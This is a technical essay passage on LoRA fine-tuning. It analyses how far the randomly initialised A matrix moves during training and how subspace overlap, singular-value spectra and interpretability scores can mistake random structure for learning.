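Guo and colleagues anticipated the objection that their A matrices were alike because training hadn't changed them. In an appendix, they compare each client's trained A with its initial values and confirm that training updated it. This is good evidence against concluding from the crossed experiments that A learns nothing. But it doesn't establish the shared-knowledge interpretation, since matrices that start out the same will still be alike after a small update.

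A very small update can change how A responds to particular inputs. In the running example, a row of the initial A has a length of about 0.58, and its dot product with a given unit vector v is typically about 0.009. If training adds 0.009 times v to the row, that addition contributes as much to the row's response to v as the random values do. The addition is 1.6% of the row's length, and the cosine between the row before and after training would be about 0.9999.

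The overlap between seeds is just as insensitive. Suppose two adapters with different seeds both learn to respond to v, so that each row space captures a share s of it, and are otherwise random. Their overlap is then approximately

s²/r + r/d_in.

At r = 16 and d_in = 4096, the overlap doubles from its chance value of 0.004 only when s reaches 0.25. By then the projection of v onto each row space is eight times as long as it would be by chance. But on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, an overlap of 0.008 would make the two matrices look unrelated.

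The crossed experiments measure where most of A's directions come from, but an adapter can inherit nearly all of its directions from the seed and still have learned the one that matters for its task. The crossed experiments can therefore be right even though the rank-1 backdoor adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues had demonstrably learned their triggers.

A second experiment by Du and colleagues contains signs of such learning. They trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2, a small language model, on short template-written sentences about films or products, with the task of judging either sentiment or tense. This time they used AdamW, a variant of Adam, where the RoBERTa experiment had used plain gradient descent. The table gives the mean overlap between A matrices:

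| Pair of adapters | Same initial A | Different initial A |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain, same task | 0.941 | 0.081 |
| Different domains, same task | 0.908 | 0.069 |
| Same domain, different tasks | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Different domains, different tasks | 0.822 | 0.036 |

The initial A has by far the largest effect, but every pair with different initial values still overlaps roughly 7 to 15 times as much as untrained matrices would by chance (4/768, or 0.005). If a single learned direction accounted for the whole excess, each row space would capture about 55% of that direction for pairs with the same domain and task and about 35% for pairs that share neither, compared with 0.5% for a random row space.

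Du and colleagues describe the extra overlap between same-task pairs as slight, which is true on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with chance, though, it is substantial evidence that training put common directions into A. The RoBERTa experiment found almost no extra overlap, but it differed in optimiser, model, rank and task, so we can't tell from the two results which of these makes A learn more.

These results also don't identify the common directions. All the prompts have the same layout, so the part of the overlap that every pair of adapters shares could come from an average input common to all the prompts. The extra overlap between same-task adapters is harder to explain this way, because adapters trained on different tasks in the same domain overlapped less even though their prompts contained the same sentences. But each prompt began with an instruction for its task, so same-task adapters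 also shared that text. A may have learned directions that help with the task, or only directions along which the instruction text has large components.

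## Measuring how far A has moved from its starting values

The comparisons between seeds show that most of A's directions come from its initial values, but they don't measure how far any single A moved during training. A researcher can measure that with one adapter and its seed, by comparing the trained A with its own A₀. The algebra of the first few training steps explains much of what such comparisons show.

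### Why A moves later than B

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight, summed over a batch. Leaving the scaling factor aside, the chain rule gives the two gradients that Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) start from in *LoRA-TSD*, a paper on optimisers for LoRA:

gradient for B = GAᵀ, gradient for A = BᵀG.

With B at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent, with step size η, changes only B and takes it to −ηG₀A₀ᵀ. The second step is the first to move A, and its displacement is then

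A − A₀ = −ηBᵀG₁ = η²A₀G₀ᵀG₁,

where G₀ and G₁ are the gradients at the two steps. B's early movement is proportional to η and A's to η². Halving the learning rate halves the first and quarters the second.

Suppose now that G stays roughly constant for t steps. B grows in proportion to ηt, and the displacement of A is about ½(ηt)²A₀GᵀG. If a single input direction v dominates the gradient, so that G = σuvᵀ with u and v of length 1, the displacement becomes

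½(ηtσ)²(A₀v)vᵀ.

Each row of A gains a multiple of v proportional to its existing dot product with v, so early gradient descent amplifies the response to v that A₀ had by chance. The random seed therefore determines which rows come to look like detectors for v, and with which sign, even though v itself comes from the data.

Two papers turn the slow start into a theorem. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) proves that after T steps of stochastic gradient descent the adapted weight is

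W₀ − η(ΣGₜ)A₀ᵀA₀,

up to an error of order η³. That is the formula for an A that never moves. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) derives the same expression as the leading term when η goes to zero and the number of steps stays fixed. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) goes further and concludes that A functions more as a random perturbation than as a parameter that captures knowledge.

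The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. If η shrinks while T stays fixed, the parameters move less during training, and over a short enough distance A will always move less than B. The displacement depends on ηt, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves it about the same. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while most of the LoRA experiments described so far used Adam or a similar optimizer.

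### What Adam changes

Adam divides each entry's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) points out that this normalisation keeps the updates to A and B at a constant size, which plain gradient descent doesn't do. The first update to A is zero, but with Adam's standard settings the second moves each entry by about 0.74 times the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, provided it is well above the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

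From then on, an entry moves by roughly one learning rate per step. How far it gets depends on whether the steps agree in sign. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 90 steps in the same direction add up to 0.009, the typical initial size of an entry in the running example. If the signs are random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and covering 0.009 takes about 8,100 of them. At other learning rates, the steps needed are:

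| Learning rate | Steps of the same sign | Steps of random sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1,800 | 3.3 million |
| 0.00005 | 180 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 0.0003 | 30 | 900 |
| 0.0005 | 18 | 330 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3 |

Under Adam, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 could therefore move A's entries by between a third of their initial size and eleven times that size. These figures assume a constant learning rate; one that falls linearly to zero would halve the upper figure, which assumes that every update has the same sign. This range is too wide to assume that A stayed close to its starting values without measuring it.

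The initial scale matters as much as the learning rate. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* describes a Gaussian initialisation in Hugging Face's library with a standard deviation of 1/r. At rank 16 that is 0.0625, about seven times the size of the Kaiming entries. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an entry needs 625 steps of the same sign to move by that amount. The same training would make this A look much more frozen, even though its entries had moved just as far.

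A's response to an input can change far faster than its entries do. For a single token, every row of A's gradient is a multiple of the input x. If Adam keeps only the signs, one step changes a row by η times the signs of x, or by the opposite. The row's dot product with x then changes by

η(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₄₀₉₆|).

*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* bases its scaling analysis on this argument. If the entries of x follow a standard normal distribution, their absolute values sum to about 3,270, so a step at a learning rate of 0.0001 changes the dot product by 0.33. The initial dot product typically has a size of 0.58. Two steps therefore change the dot product by more than its initial size, while each entry of the row moves by only about 2% of its own. The effect on the dot product is larger because the changes to all 4,096 entries push it in the same direction.

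This is the fastest case, because a real batch contains many tokens whose gradients partly cancel. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) assumes this alignment between A's updates and the input in its theory, but reports that with minibatches the alignment varied with the module and the stage of training.

### Computing the overlap with A₀

The measurement takes four steps for each adapted layer:

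1. Regenerate A₀ from the seed, or load a checkpoint saved before the first step.
2. Orthonormalise the rows of A₀ and of A separately, for instance with a QR decomposition of each transpose. The results, Q₀ and Q, have r rows and d_in columns.
3. Compute the r by r matrix Q₀Qᵀ and its singular values, which are the cosines of the r principal angles.
4. Average the squares of these cosines to get the overlap.

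Regenerating A₀ from its seed is the easiest step to get wrong. The seed reproduces A₀ only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order, so a different library version, device or order of creating the layers can give unrelated values. One check is to compute the entrywise cosine between the trained A and the regenerated A₀. For two unrelated matrices with 65,536 entries, this cosine is typically within about 0.004 of zero, so if it is that small in every layer, the regeneration probably failed. Without the seed or an early checkpoint, other controls must replace A₀.

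An overlap of 1 means that training has at most mixed or rescaled the rows of A.

The expected overlap between two unrelated subspaces is r/d_in, or about 0.004 in the running example. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) uses a symmetry argument in one of its proofs that explains why. If a fixed unit vector is projected onto a random r-dimensional subspace, the length of the projection has the same distribution as the length of the first r coordinates of a random unit vector. The squares of that random vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so the first 16 add up to 16/4096 on average.

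The overlap between unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces varies little because it combines 256 squared dot products. It nearly always falls between 0.003 and 0.005. The individual cosines vary more. The largest of the 16 is about 2√(r/d_in), or 0.125, and the smallest is close to zero. A largest cosine of 0.12 between two adapters is therefore not evidence that they share a direction.

Ban and Ji call this quantity similarity, and *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) calls it an alignment score. The original LoRA paper already used a version that divides by the smaller dimension to compare subspaces of different dimensions.

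The entrywise cosine can be about zero even when the overlap is nearly complete. If A has barely moved, its cosine with A₀ is nearly 1. Reversing the sign of eight of the 16 rows of A and of the eight matching columns of B lowers that cosine to about zero, but doesn't change the function the adapter computes or the overlap with A₀. Ban and Ji reject the entrywise cosine for this reason.

Training is unlikely to flip whole rows, so within one run the two measures usually indicate similar amounts of movement. Let δ be the length of the displacement divided by the length of A₀, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If the displacement spreads over many input directions, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + δ²) and the overlap is about 1/(1 + δ²). A displacement half as long as A₀ gives a cosine of 0.89 and an overlap of 0.80, and one a twentieth as long gives 0.999 and 0.998. Since both measures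 stay close to 1 when the displacement is small, δ is worth reporting alongside them. The smallest δ that can be measured depends on the file format. Saving A in the 16-bit format bfloat16 displaces it by roughly 0.15% through rounding alone.

### What the before-and-after measurements found

Ban and Ji compared the A and B matrices of their LLaMA2-7B summarisation adapter at the second training step and at the end of training. They didn't use the initial matrices because B starts at zero and has no column space to compare. The overlap between the two checkpoints was high for A in every layer and much lower for B. They also compared the matrices column by column. Each column of A holds the r numbers that multiply one input coordinate, and these columns changed mainly in length and little in direction. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment with federated training, and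 in a Qwen2-7B adapter trained on 3,000 English examples.

Choosing the second step makes almost no difference for A. A's first update is zero, and with an Adam-type optimiser at their learning rate of 0.0003, the second update would change an entry by about 0.0002, or 2% of its initial size.

The contrast between A and B is hard to interpret. After two steps at that rate, B's entries are at most about 0.0006 in size, while A's are about 0.009. If training then moves both matrices by the same distance, B turns through a much larger angle because it started out much smaller. The low overlap for B shows that its first two updates were a poor guide to where it would end up, but it doesn't show that B moved further than A.

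The runs were also short. For the Qwen2 adapter, three epochs at a batch size of 32 come to about 280 steps, or 140 if the two gradient-accumulation steps double the effective batch. In the running example, entries of A whose updates had random signs would move by about 39% of their initial size in 140 steps and 56% in 280, and less with a decaying learning rate. A run of several thousand steps at the same rate could move A much further.

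Liu and colleagues tracked the subspaces over a wider range of conditions. They used Adam to train rank-16 adapters on the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and others used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group's average.

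They took the singular value decomposition of BA at step 5 and at later steps, and measured the overlap with step 5 separately for the left singular vectors (output directions) and the right singular vectors (input directions). When B has full rank, the right singular vectors span the row space of A, so their overlap is the overlap between A's row space at step 5 and its row space at the later step.

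When B started at zero, the left subspace generally turned more than the right. When Liu and colleagues started A at zero and B at random values, the right subspace turned more. The matrix that starts with random values therefore keeps more of its early subspace. Zhu and colleagues found a similar reversal between adapters, while Liu and colleagues found it within single runs, on newer models and under both kinds of training.

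GRPO rotated the subspaces faster than supervised training at small learning rates, and the gap narrowed at larger ones. Liu and colleagues traced this difference to one step in GRPO, subtracting the group's average reward. Training on the model's own correct answers behaved like supervised training until they added this step, which made it behave like GRPO. In their theory, answers to the same problem share a gradient component that keeps pulling the adapter towards the same directions, and the subtraction cancels most of that component.

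The faster turning under reinforcement learning was in the left subspace when B started at zero and in the right subspace when A did. The default initialisation sets B to zero, so the extra movement is mostly on B's side and does not show that reinforcement learning gives A more of a chance to learn.

Step 5 is a good substitute for A₀ at the lower learning rates but not at the highest. A can receive four nonzero updates by that step. At a rate of 0.00005 they add up to at most 0.0002 per entry, but at 0.005 they can reach 0.02, more than twice an entry's initial size in the running example. The highest rate matters little in practice, because it ruined the models. In Liu and colleagues' supervised runs with Adam on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the GSM8K problems was 43% at a rate of 0.00005 and 0.6% at 0.005. Their curves average over all of a model's adapted layers, so a few layers in which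 A turned a long way could go unnoticed.

Liao and Yu measured something closer to what the adapter does with its inputs. They split its output, apart from the scaling factor, into two terms:

BAx = BA₀x + B(A − A₀)x.

The first term is the product of the trained B and the initial A, and the second comes from A's displacement from its initial value. In fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B with the standard initialisation, the first term was larger. When Liao and Yu reduced the initial variance of A from order 1/d_in to order 1/d_in², the second term dominated.

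They call the first term noise and the second signal. These names suit their purpose of finding learning rates that keep training stable, but are misleading as a description of what the adapter learned. The first term contains the trained B, so it can account for much of the adapter's performance on the task. The size of A₀ also affects the balance between the terms, whether or not A has learned anything more about its inputs.

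At a learning rate of 0.0001, the second term would have exceeded the first within a few steps if every step had been as well aligned with the input as in the single-token calculation. It didn't in these runs, so either the steps on A were smaller or much of A's movement was not aligned with the inputs.

### A small displacement can change one response a lot

All these measurements average over directions, so they can miss the one direction that matters, as the overlap between seeds can. An artificial example shows how much they can miss.

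Take the A₀ of the running example, which has a length of 2.31 as one long list of numbers. Add a displacement 5% as long, with every row moving along the same input direction v:

A = A₀ + cvᵀ.

Here v has length 1 and c is a list of 16 numbers with length 0.115. Before the change, A₀v has a typical length of 0.036. If c is perpendicular to A₀v, the new response has a length of

√(0.036² + 0.115²) = 0.121,

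which is about 3.35 times the old one. If c points the same way as A₀v, as in the early steps of plain gradient descent, the response rises 4.2 times.

The overlap barely registers this. Any weighted sum of rows whose weights are perpendicular to c cancels the displacement, so A and A₀ share a 15-dimensional subspace and 15 of the 16 principal angles remain zero. The rows of A₀ are nearly perpendicular to each other and have a length of about 0.58. The one direction that does move therefore tilts by an angle whose tangent is 0.115/0.58, or 0.2, which makes the angle about 11 degrees. Its squared cosine is 0.962, and the overlap is

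(15 + 0.962)/16 = 0.998.

A displacement of the same length in random directions gives nearly the same summary figures:

| Comparison with A₀ | 5% displacement along v | 5% displacement in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Entrywise cosine | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Largest principal angle | 11° | 3° |
| Length of the response to v | 3.35 times | within about 1% of the original |

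An overlap of 0.998 is compatible with a large learned preference or with none. The individual angles are more informative than their average because a single large angle suggests that the movement was concentrated. One can also look for a planted direction in the matrix's singular values.

The smallest principal angle would not be a useful measure of how far A has moved, because it stays at zero as long as a single direction in A's row space is unchanged. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) uses this angle to summarise the relation between two tasks' gradient subspaces, which may suit a study of interference between tasks.

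A much longer displacement along v wouldn't lower the overlap much either. It can change only one principal angle, so at rank 16 the overlap cannot fall below 15/16, or about 0.94, even if the row space comes to contain v. More generally, a displacement confined to k input directions leaves the overlap at or above 1 − k/r, so one learned direction can bring it to zero only at rank 1. An adapter of rank 16 could learn two detectors perfectly and still have an overlap of 0.875 with its seed, which most readers would take to mean that A had hardly changed.

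The effect also appears in real inputs that lie only partly along v. If a tenth of an input's squared length lies along v, the displacement roughly doubles the squared length of Ax on average. For an input unrelated to v, the displacement contributes only about 5% as much to Ax as A₀ does. A measurement like Liao and Yu's, averaged over ordinary text, would therefore show the initial values dominating Ax, even though the adapter had come to respond much more strongly to v than to other directions.

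A claim about what A learned therefore needs a separate test of the displacement. The simplest is to divide the length of Ax by the length of A₀x for the same input x. This removes any preference A got from its seed, which makes the test more sensitive than a comparison with fresh random matrices. At rank 16, the length of a random matrix's response to v varies by about 18% between draws, so a learned increase of 30% would be hard to distinguish from chance. A randomly directed displacement of 5% changes the ratio by only about 1%, so a 30% increase in the ratio is easy to detect.

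Random directions are a lenient baseline for a displacement. The gradient for A is a sum of multiples of the inputs, so training on almost any text will push A along directions that the layer's inputs have in common, and the ratio will rise for nearly any input. Suppose someone claims that an adapter learned to detect French. If the ratio is 1.3 for both French sentences and comparable German ones, the displacement strengthened a response common to both. If it is 1.3 for French and 1.0 for German, A has moved towards something that distinguishes the two.

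## What an untrained random A already looks like

Someone who downloads an adapter may have neither its seed nor an early checkpoint, and without A₀ they can't measure how far training moved A. They can still compare the trained A with untrained matrices initialized the same way. They can compare singular values, which requires no input data, or responses to the inputs that reach the layer.

### A nearly flat spectrum

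If the 16 rows of A in the running example were exactly perpendicular and equally long, all 16 singular values would equal the rows' length, 0.577. Random rows come close to this. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/64, and these small overlaps spread the singular values slightly.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes the spread. Take an r by d_in matrix with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ. As r and d_in grow in a fixed ratio γ = r/d_in, the singular values fill the interval from

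σ(√d_in − √r) to σ(√d_in + √r).

Within it, the squared singular values divided by σ²d_in, written λ, have the density

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), with λ₊ = (1 + √γ)² and λ₋ = (1 − √γ)².

In the running example, σ is 0.00902, √d_in is 64 and √r is 4. The singular values therefore lie between about 0.541 and 0.613, so the largest is at most about 1.13 times the smallest. Uniform and Gaussian entries give the same interval because the formula depends only on their variance.

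The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest grows with the rank. An untrained A with 256 rows has singular values between 0.433 and 0.722, a ratio of 1.67, so a steeper spectrum at a higher rank is not a sign of learning. The singular values of full weight matrices can vary much more. In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) prove that the singular values of certain weight matrices start out within a modest ratio of each other. In two kinds of transformer, they found that most of the corresponding eigenvalues stayed within a factor of 100 for most of training. They call these eigenvalues concentrated, though a factor of 100 allows a tenfold range of singular values.

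### How large a learned direction must be to show

Suppose training adds cvᵀ to A₀, where v is an input direction of length 1 and c is a list of r numbers with length θ. One might expect even a small θ to push one singular value out of the top of the interval. In fact there is a threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described it in 2005 for covariance matrices, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, extended it to many other random matrices. The version for rectangular matrices comes from the same two authors' *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011). In the limit of large matrices, the largest singular value moves only if θ exceeds

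σ(r·d_in)^¼,

which is 0.00902 × 16, or about 0.144, in the running example.

The threshold exists because random initialization already makes some combinations of rows longer than others. Among weighted sums of the rows whose squared weights add up to 1, the average squared length is about 0.33, and the largest is about 0.04 higher. The planted direction in the preceding section had θ = 0.115, so when c is perpendicular to A₀v, it adds at most about 0.015 to the squared length of any such sum, which is too little to stand out from the differences that existed before training.

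Above the threshold, the largest singular value approaches

√((θ² + σ²d_in)(θ² + σ²r)) / θ.

The table shows these results for the running example, again with c perpendicular to A₀v. Its last column gives the share of v that lies along the top right singular vector, the input direction that A stretches most.

| θ | θ relative to the length of A₀ | Response to v, relative to A₀ | Largest singular value | Share of v along the top singular vector |
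|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 5% | 3.4 times | 0.613 | about 0 |
| 0.144 | 6% | 4.1 times | 0.613 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 5.6 times | 0.621 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 8.4 times | 0.655 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 13.9 times | 0.766 | 43% |

A trained A can therefore respond to v more than three times as strongly as it did before training and still have the spectrum of an untrained matrix, so a random-looking spectrum does not prove that A learned nothing. If c points the same way as A₀v, a displacement of 0.115 is almost exactly at the threshold. At the threshold, c is (d_in/r)^¼ times as long as the typical A₀v, a factor of 4 here and larger at lower ranks.

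A singular value above the interval does not prove that training added a new input direction either. Lengthening one row by 20% without changing its direction raises the largest singular value to about 0.7 but leaves the row space unchanged.

Extra information makes a learned direction much easier to find. With A₀, one can take the singular values of the displacement instead of those of A. If the rest of the displacement is random and 5% as long as A₀, the threshold falls to 0.007, and the planted direction's singular value is 16 times that. Choosing v in advance also helps, because using the spectrum means searching every direction at once, which makes it a weak test. For a single direction chosen beforehand, only 5% of untrained matrices produce an output more than 1.28 times the typical length, so an output 3.4 times the typical length would stand out.

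### Why 16 rows call for simulated spectra

These formulas describe very large matrices, but A has only 16 rows. In a finite matrix, the end of the interval is not a strict limit, and some untrained draws exceed it.

In *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) drew 5,000 pure-noise Gaussian matrices of size 128 by 128, and the largest singular value exceeded the theoretical edge in 12.9% of them. They then set a cutoff from simulated noise so that only 5% of noise matrices would pass, and planted directions of several sizes. For matrices of this size with σ = 1, the theoretical threshold for detecting a planted direction is 11.3. A direction of size 8.5 passed the cutoff 8.9% of the time, compared with 5% for noise alone. A direction of size 12 passed 31% of the time, and one of size 18 always passed. Detection in matrices of this size therefore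 improves gradually above the threshold.

Simulation avoids having to trust the limit. The standard method is parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965 for deciding how many factors to keep in a factor analysis. For a down-projection it takes three steps:

1. Draw about 1,000 matrices of A's shape from the recipe that initialised it, and rescale each to the trained A's overall length.
2. Compute the 16 singular values of each draw and sort them.
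3. Compare the trained A's largest value with the 1,000 largest values, its second largest with the 1,000 second largest, and so on.

The rescaling matters because undirected movement also enlarges A. A random displacement with half the norm of A₀ raises σ by 12% and shifts the interval of singular values to between 0.605 and 0.686. Most of the singular values would then exceed 0.613 even though A had learned no particular direction. The ratio of the largest to the smallest would still be about 1.13.

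The draws should also come from the distribution used to initialize A. At d_in = 4096, the squared lengths of rows with uniform entries typically differ from the mean by 1.4%, compared with 2.2% for Gaussian rows. This difference vanishes in the limit of large matrices, but with 16 rows it makes the Gaussian spectrum slightly wider. An A that started uniform would therefore pass as random slightly too easily if compared with Gaussian draws.

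Larger mismatches between the simulated and actual noise can make the test unreliable. Ahnouch and Elaachak calibrated their procedure on Gaussian noise, then ran it on other kinds of noise, also without a planted direction. The procedure reported at least one component in 9% of the Gaussian matrices, 44% of heavy-tailed ones, 90% of block-correlated ones and 98% of those with anisotropic rows. Training could well leave A with similarly uneven noise, since some input coordinates receive larger or more consistent updates than others. If a trained A fails the simulated test, it has therefore changed in some way that pure rescaling doesn't explain, but this doesn't show that it learned to detect something.

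At rank 1 the spectrum is useless, because A's only singular value is the length of its row, which carries no information about direction. Claims about rank-1 adapters therefore have to rest on responses to inputs. Ahnouch and Elaachak's audit of 26 public adapters includes a related case, in which they tested the product BA. Their main null shuffled the channels of the two factors, and every module in the audit's rank-1 adapter got the least significant result possible, presumably because shuffling the entries of a row or column leaves its length unchanged.

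### How much a random A's responses vary

For a fixed input x and a random A, the squared length of Ax is a sum of r squared random numbers. Its mean is rσ²‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If the entries of A are Gaussian, or if no few entries dominate x, its standard deviation across draws is √(2/r) times that mean:

| Rank | Standard deviation, relative to the mean | Range containing 95% of draws, relative to the mean |
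|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 0.001 to 5.0 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.2 |
| 16 | 35% | 0.43 to 1.8 |
| 64 | 18% | 0.68 to 1.4 |

Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, analyse the same randomness to find out whether it hides the training data. They describe the random projection AᵀA as treating all directions equally in expectation but able to distort lengths in a single draw, and an adapter uses only one draw.

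It may seem that averaging over many inputs would remove the problem. Someone who compares 10,000 passages of code with 10,000 of prose has plenty of data, but the two averages still share one A. Let M be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs in one class. Across draws of A, the average squared length of Ax for that class has a relative standard deviation of

√(2/(rD)), where D = (tr M)² / tr(M²).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and D is an effective number of dimensions. D equals 1 if all the inputs lie along one line and 4096 if they spread evenly over every direction. More passages improve the estimate of M but don't increase D, so they don't reduce this source of variation.

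If inputs spread evenly across all directions, the class average would vary by only 0.55% between draws at rank 16. If five directions shared all of the inputs' squared length equally, it would vary by 16%. If each class had five such directions, with none in common, the ratio of the two class averages would vary by about 22%, so a 10% preference for code would be unremarkable in an untrained matrix.

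### Class separation without learning

A row can also appear selective because its dot products are higher for one class than for another. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of two classes, and let Σ be the covariance of the activations within a class. For a random row a,

- the squared difference between the class averages of a·x has an expected value of σ²‖Δ‖²;
- the variance of a·x within a class has an expected value of σ² tr Σ.

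When a random row of A projects two classes of activations, the expected squared gap between the class means divided by the expected within-class variance is ‖Δ‖²/tr Σ, where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance. This equals the squared distance between the classes divided by their spread in the original activations, so a random row preserves, on average, the class separation that the frozen model has already computed. If the layer's inputs separate French from German, many untrained rows will separate them too.

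Individual rows vary around this average. Suppose the ratio is 1, meaning that the distance between the classes equals the typical distance of an input from its own class average, and that the spread within a class involves many directions. The separation along a random row, measured in standard deviations, is then the absolute value of a standard normal variable. About a third of random rows separate the classes by more than one standard deviation, and 4.6% by more than two.

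At this rate, 448 untrained rows, as many as in the reasoning adapter that Ward and colleagues studied, would include about 20 that separate the two classes by more than two standard deviations. If the dot products are normally distributed, each of those 20 would correctly order a random pair of inputs, one from each class, at least 92% of the time, so a researcher who found one would probably call it a detector.

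Training could still produce a better row, such as one that points along Δ and so avoids most of the variation within the classes. If that variation were spread evenly over 4096 dimensions, this row's separation would be 64 times the typical value for a random row. A trained row is therefore good evidence of learned selection only if it separates the classes much better than any of several thousand random rows.

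Uneven activations make random rows look more selective. Suppose one coordinate of x is 300 for the first token of each sentence, and the other coordinates are typically of size 1. The other coordinates give a random row's dot products a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the most extreme of 10,000 ordinary tokens reaches about 2.2 in absolute value. The large coordinate alone shifts the dot product by more than that in about half of all random rows. First tokens would then fill the top or bottom of the ranking by dot product for about half the rows in an untrained A, and someone interpreting those rows would find a "start of sentence" feature in each.

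### Plausible features in random directions

Researchers have tested whether people and language models find meaning in random directions, though so far mostly outside LoRA.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) recorded BERT's final-layer vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections. They ranked the sentences by individual neurons and by random directions. Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the top ten for some direction or ten picked at random.

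Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions and 14% of the 29 random sets. The patterns covered 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. With so few directions, a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions could have gone unnoticed, but the gap between either group and the random sets is far too large to be due to chance.

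Sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to come from the same few clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the pattern in a neuron's top sentences depended on the collection of text. One neuron's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while its top sentences from Wikipedia were accounts of dated events. Checking an interpretation on a second collection would therefore rule out the interpretations of many random rows, and it takes little work.

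Later work replaced the annotators with language models and the neurons with sparse autoencoder features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and from copies with randomised weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to recognise where each feature was active using its explanation.

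The scores for trained and randomised models were similar in many settings, most clearly in the larger models. In one untrained model, a feature fired on the word "trainers" whether the text was about running shoes, people who train others or medical simulators. A random network can produce such a feature without understanding the word, because it maps the same word to similar vectors each time. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

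In a control especially relevant to A, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced every input token's vector with fresh Gaussian noise, and the scores fell to near chance. Random weights looked interpretable when given real text, so much of what the score measured was in the inputs.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder, which is closer to an untrained A in a trained network. An autoencoder has an encoder, whose rows determine when each feature fires, and a decoder, whose columns rebuild the activation. The team trained one version with the encoder frozen at random values and another with the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each decoder column could move as long as its cosine with its initial value stayed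 at 0.8 or above. They used 500 million tokens and, for the main results, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the interpretability score it reports, 0.87 against 0.90, comes from the soft-frozen version, whose encoder was free to learn which inputs to respond to. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its initial value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, while the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02. Staying near the initial values therefore limits learning in an autoencoder as little as it does in A.

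The frozen encoder is the version that resembles a random A. Its rows stay random, while training adjusts only the thresholds at which features fire and the decoder. The table gives results for one autoencoder design, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
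| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The concept-detection scores are accuracies for which guessing gives 0.5. The causal-editing score measures whether changing the features alters one fact about an entity without altering others. The frozen encoder is clearly worse than the trained one on all three measures. Across all frozen versions, layers and models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so it is too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" it. But most of the apparent success on those two measures remains when the input directions are random.

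About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. To obtain these scores, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from its top contexts, and a second copy used the description to separate 50 sequences that activated the feature from 50 that did not. This is the closest published figure to the baseline missing from the reasoning-adapter study, where gpt-5-mini rated 22% of 448 trained components as cleanly monosemantic. The 30% figure makes it unsafe to assume that random rows would score near zero. It doesn't show that the trained components did worse than random, because the two percentages come from different models and criteria.

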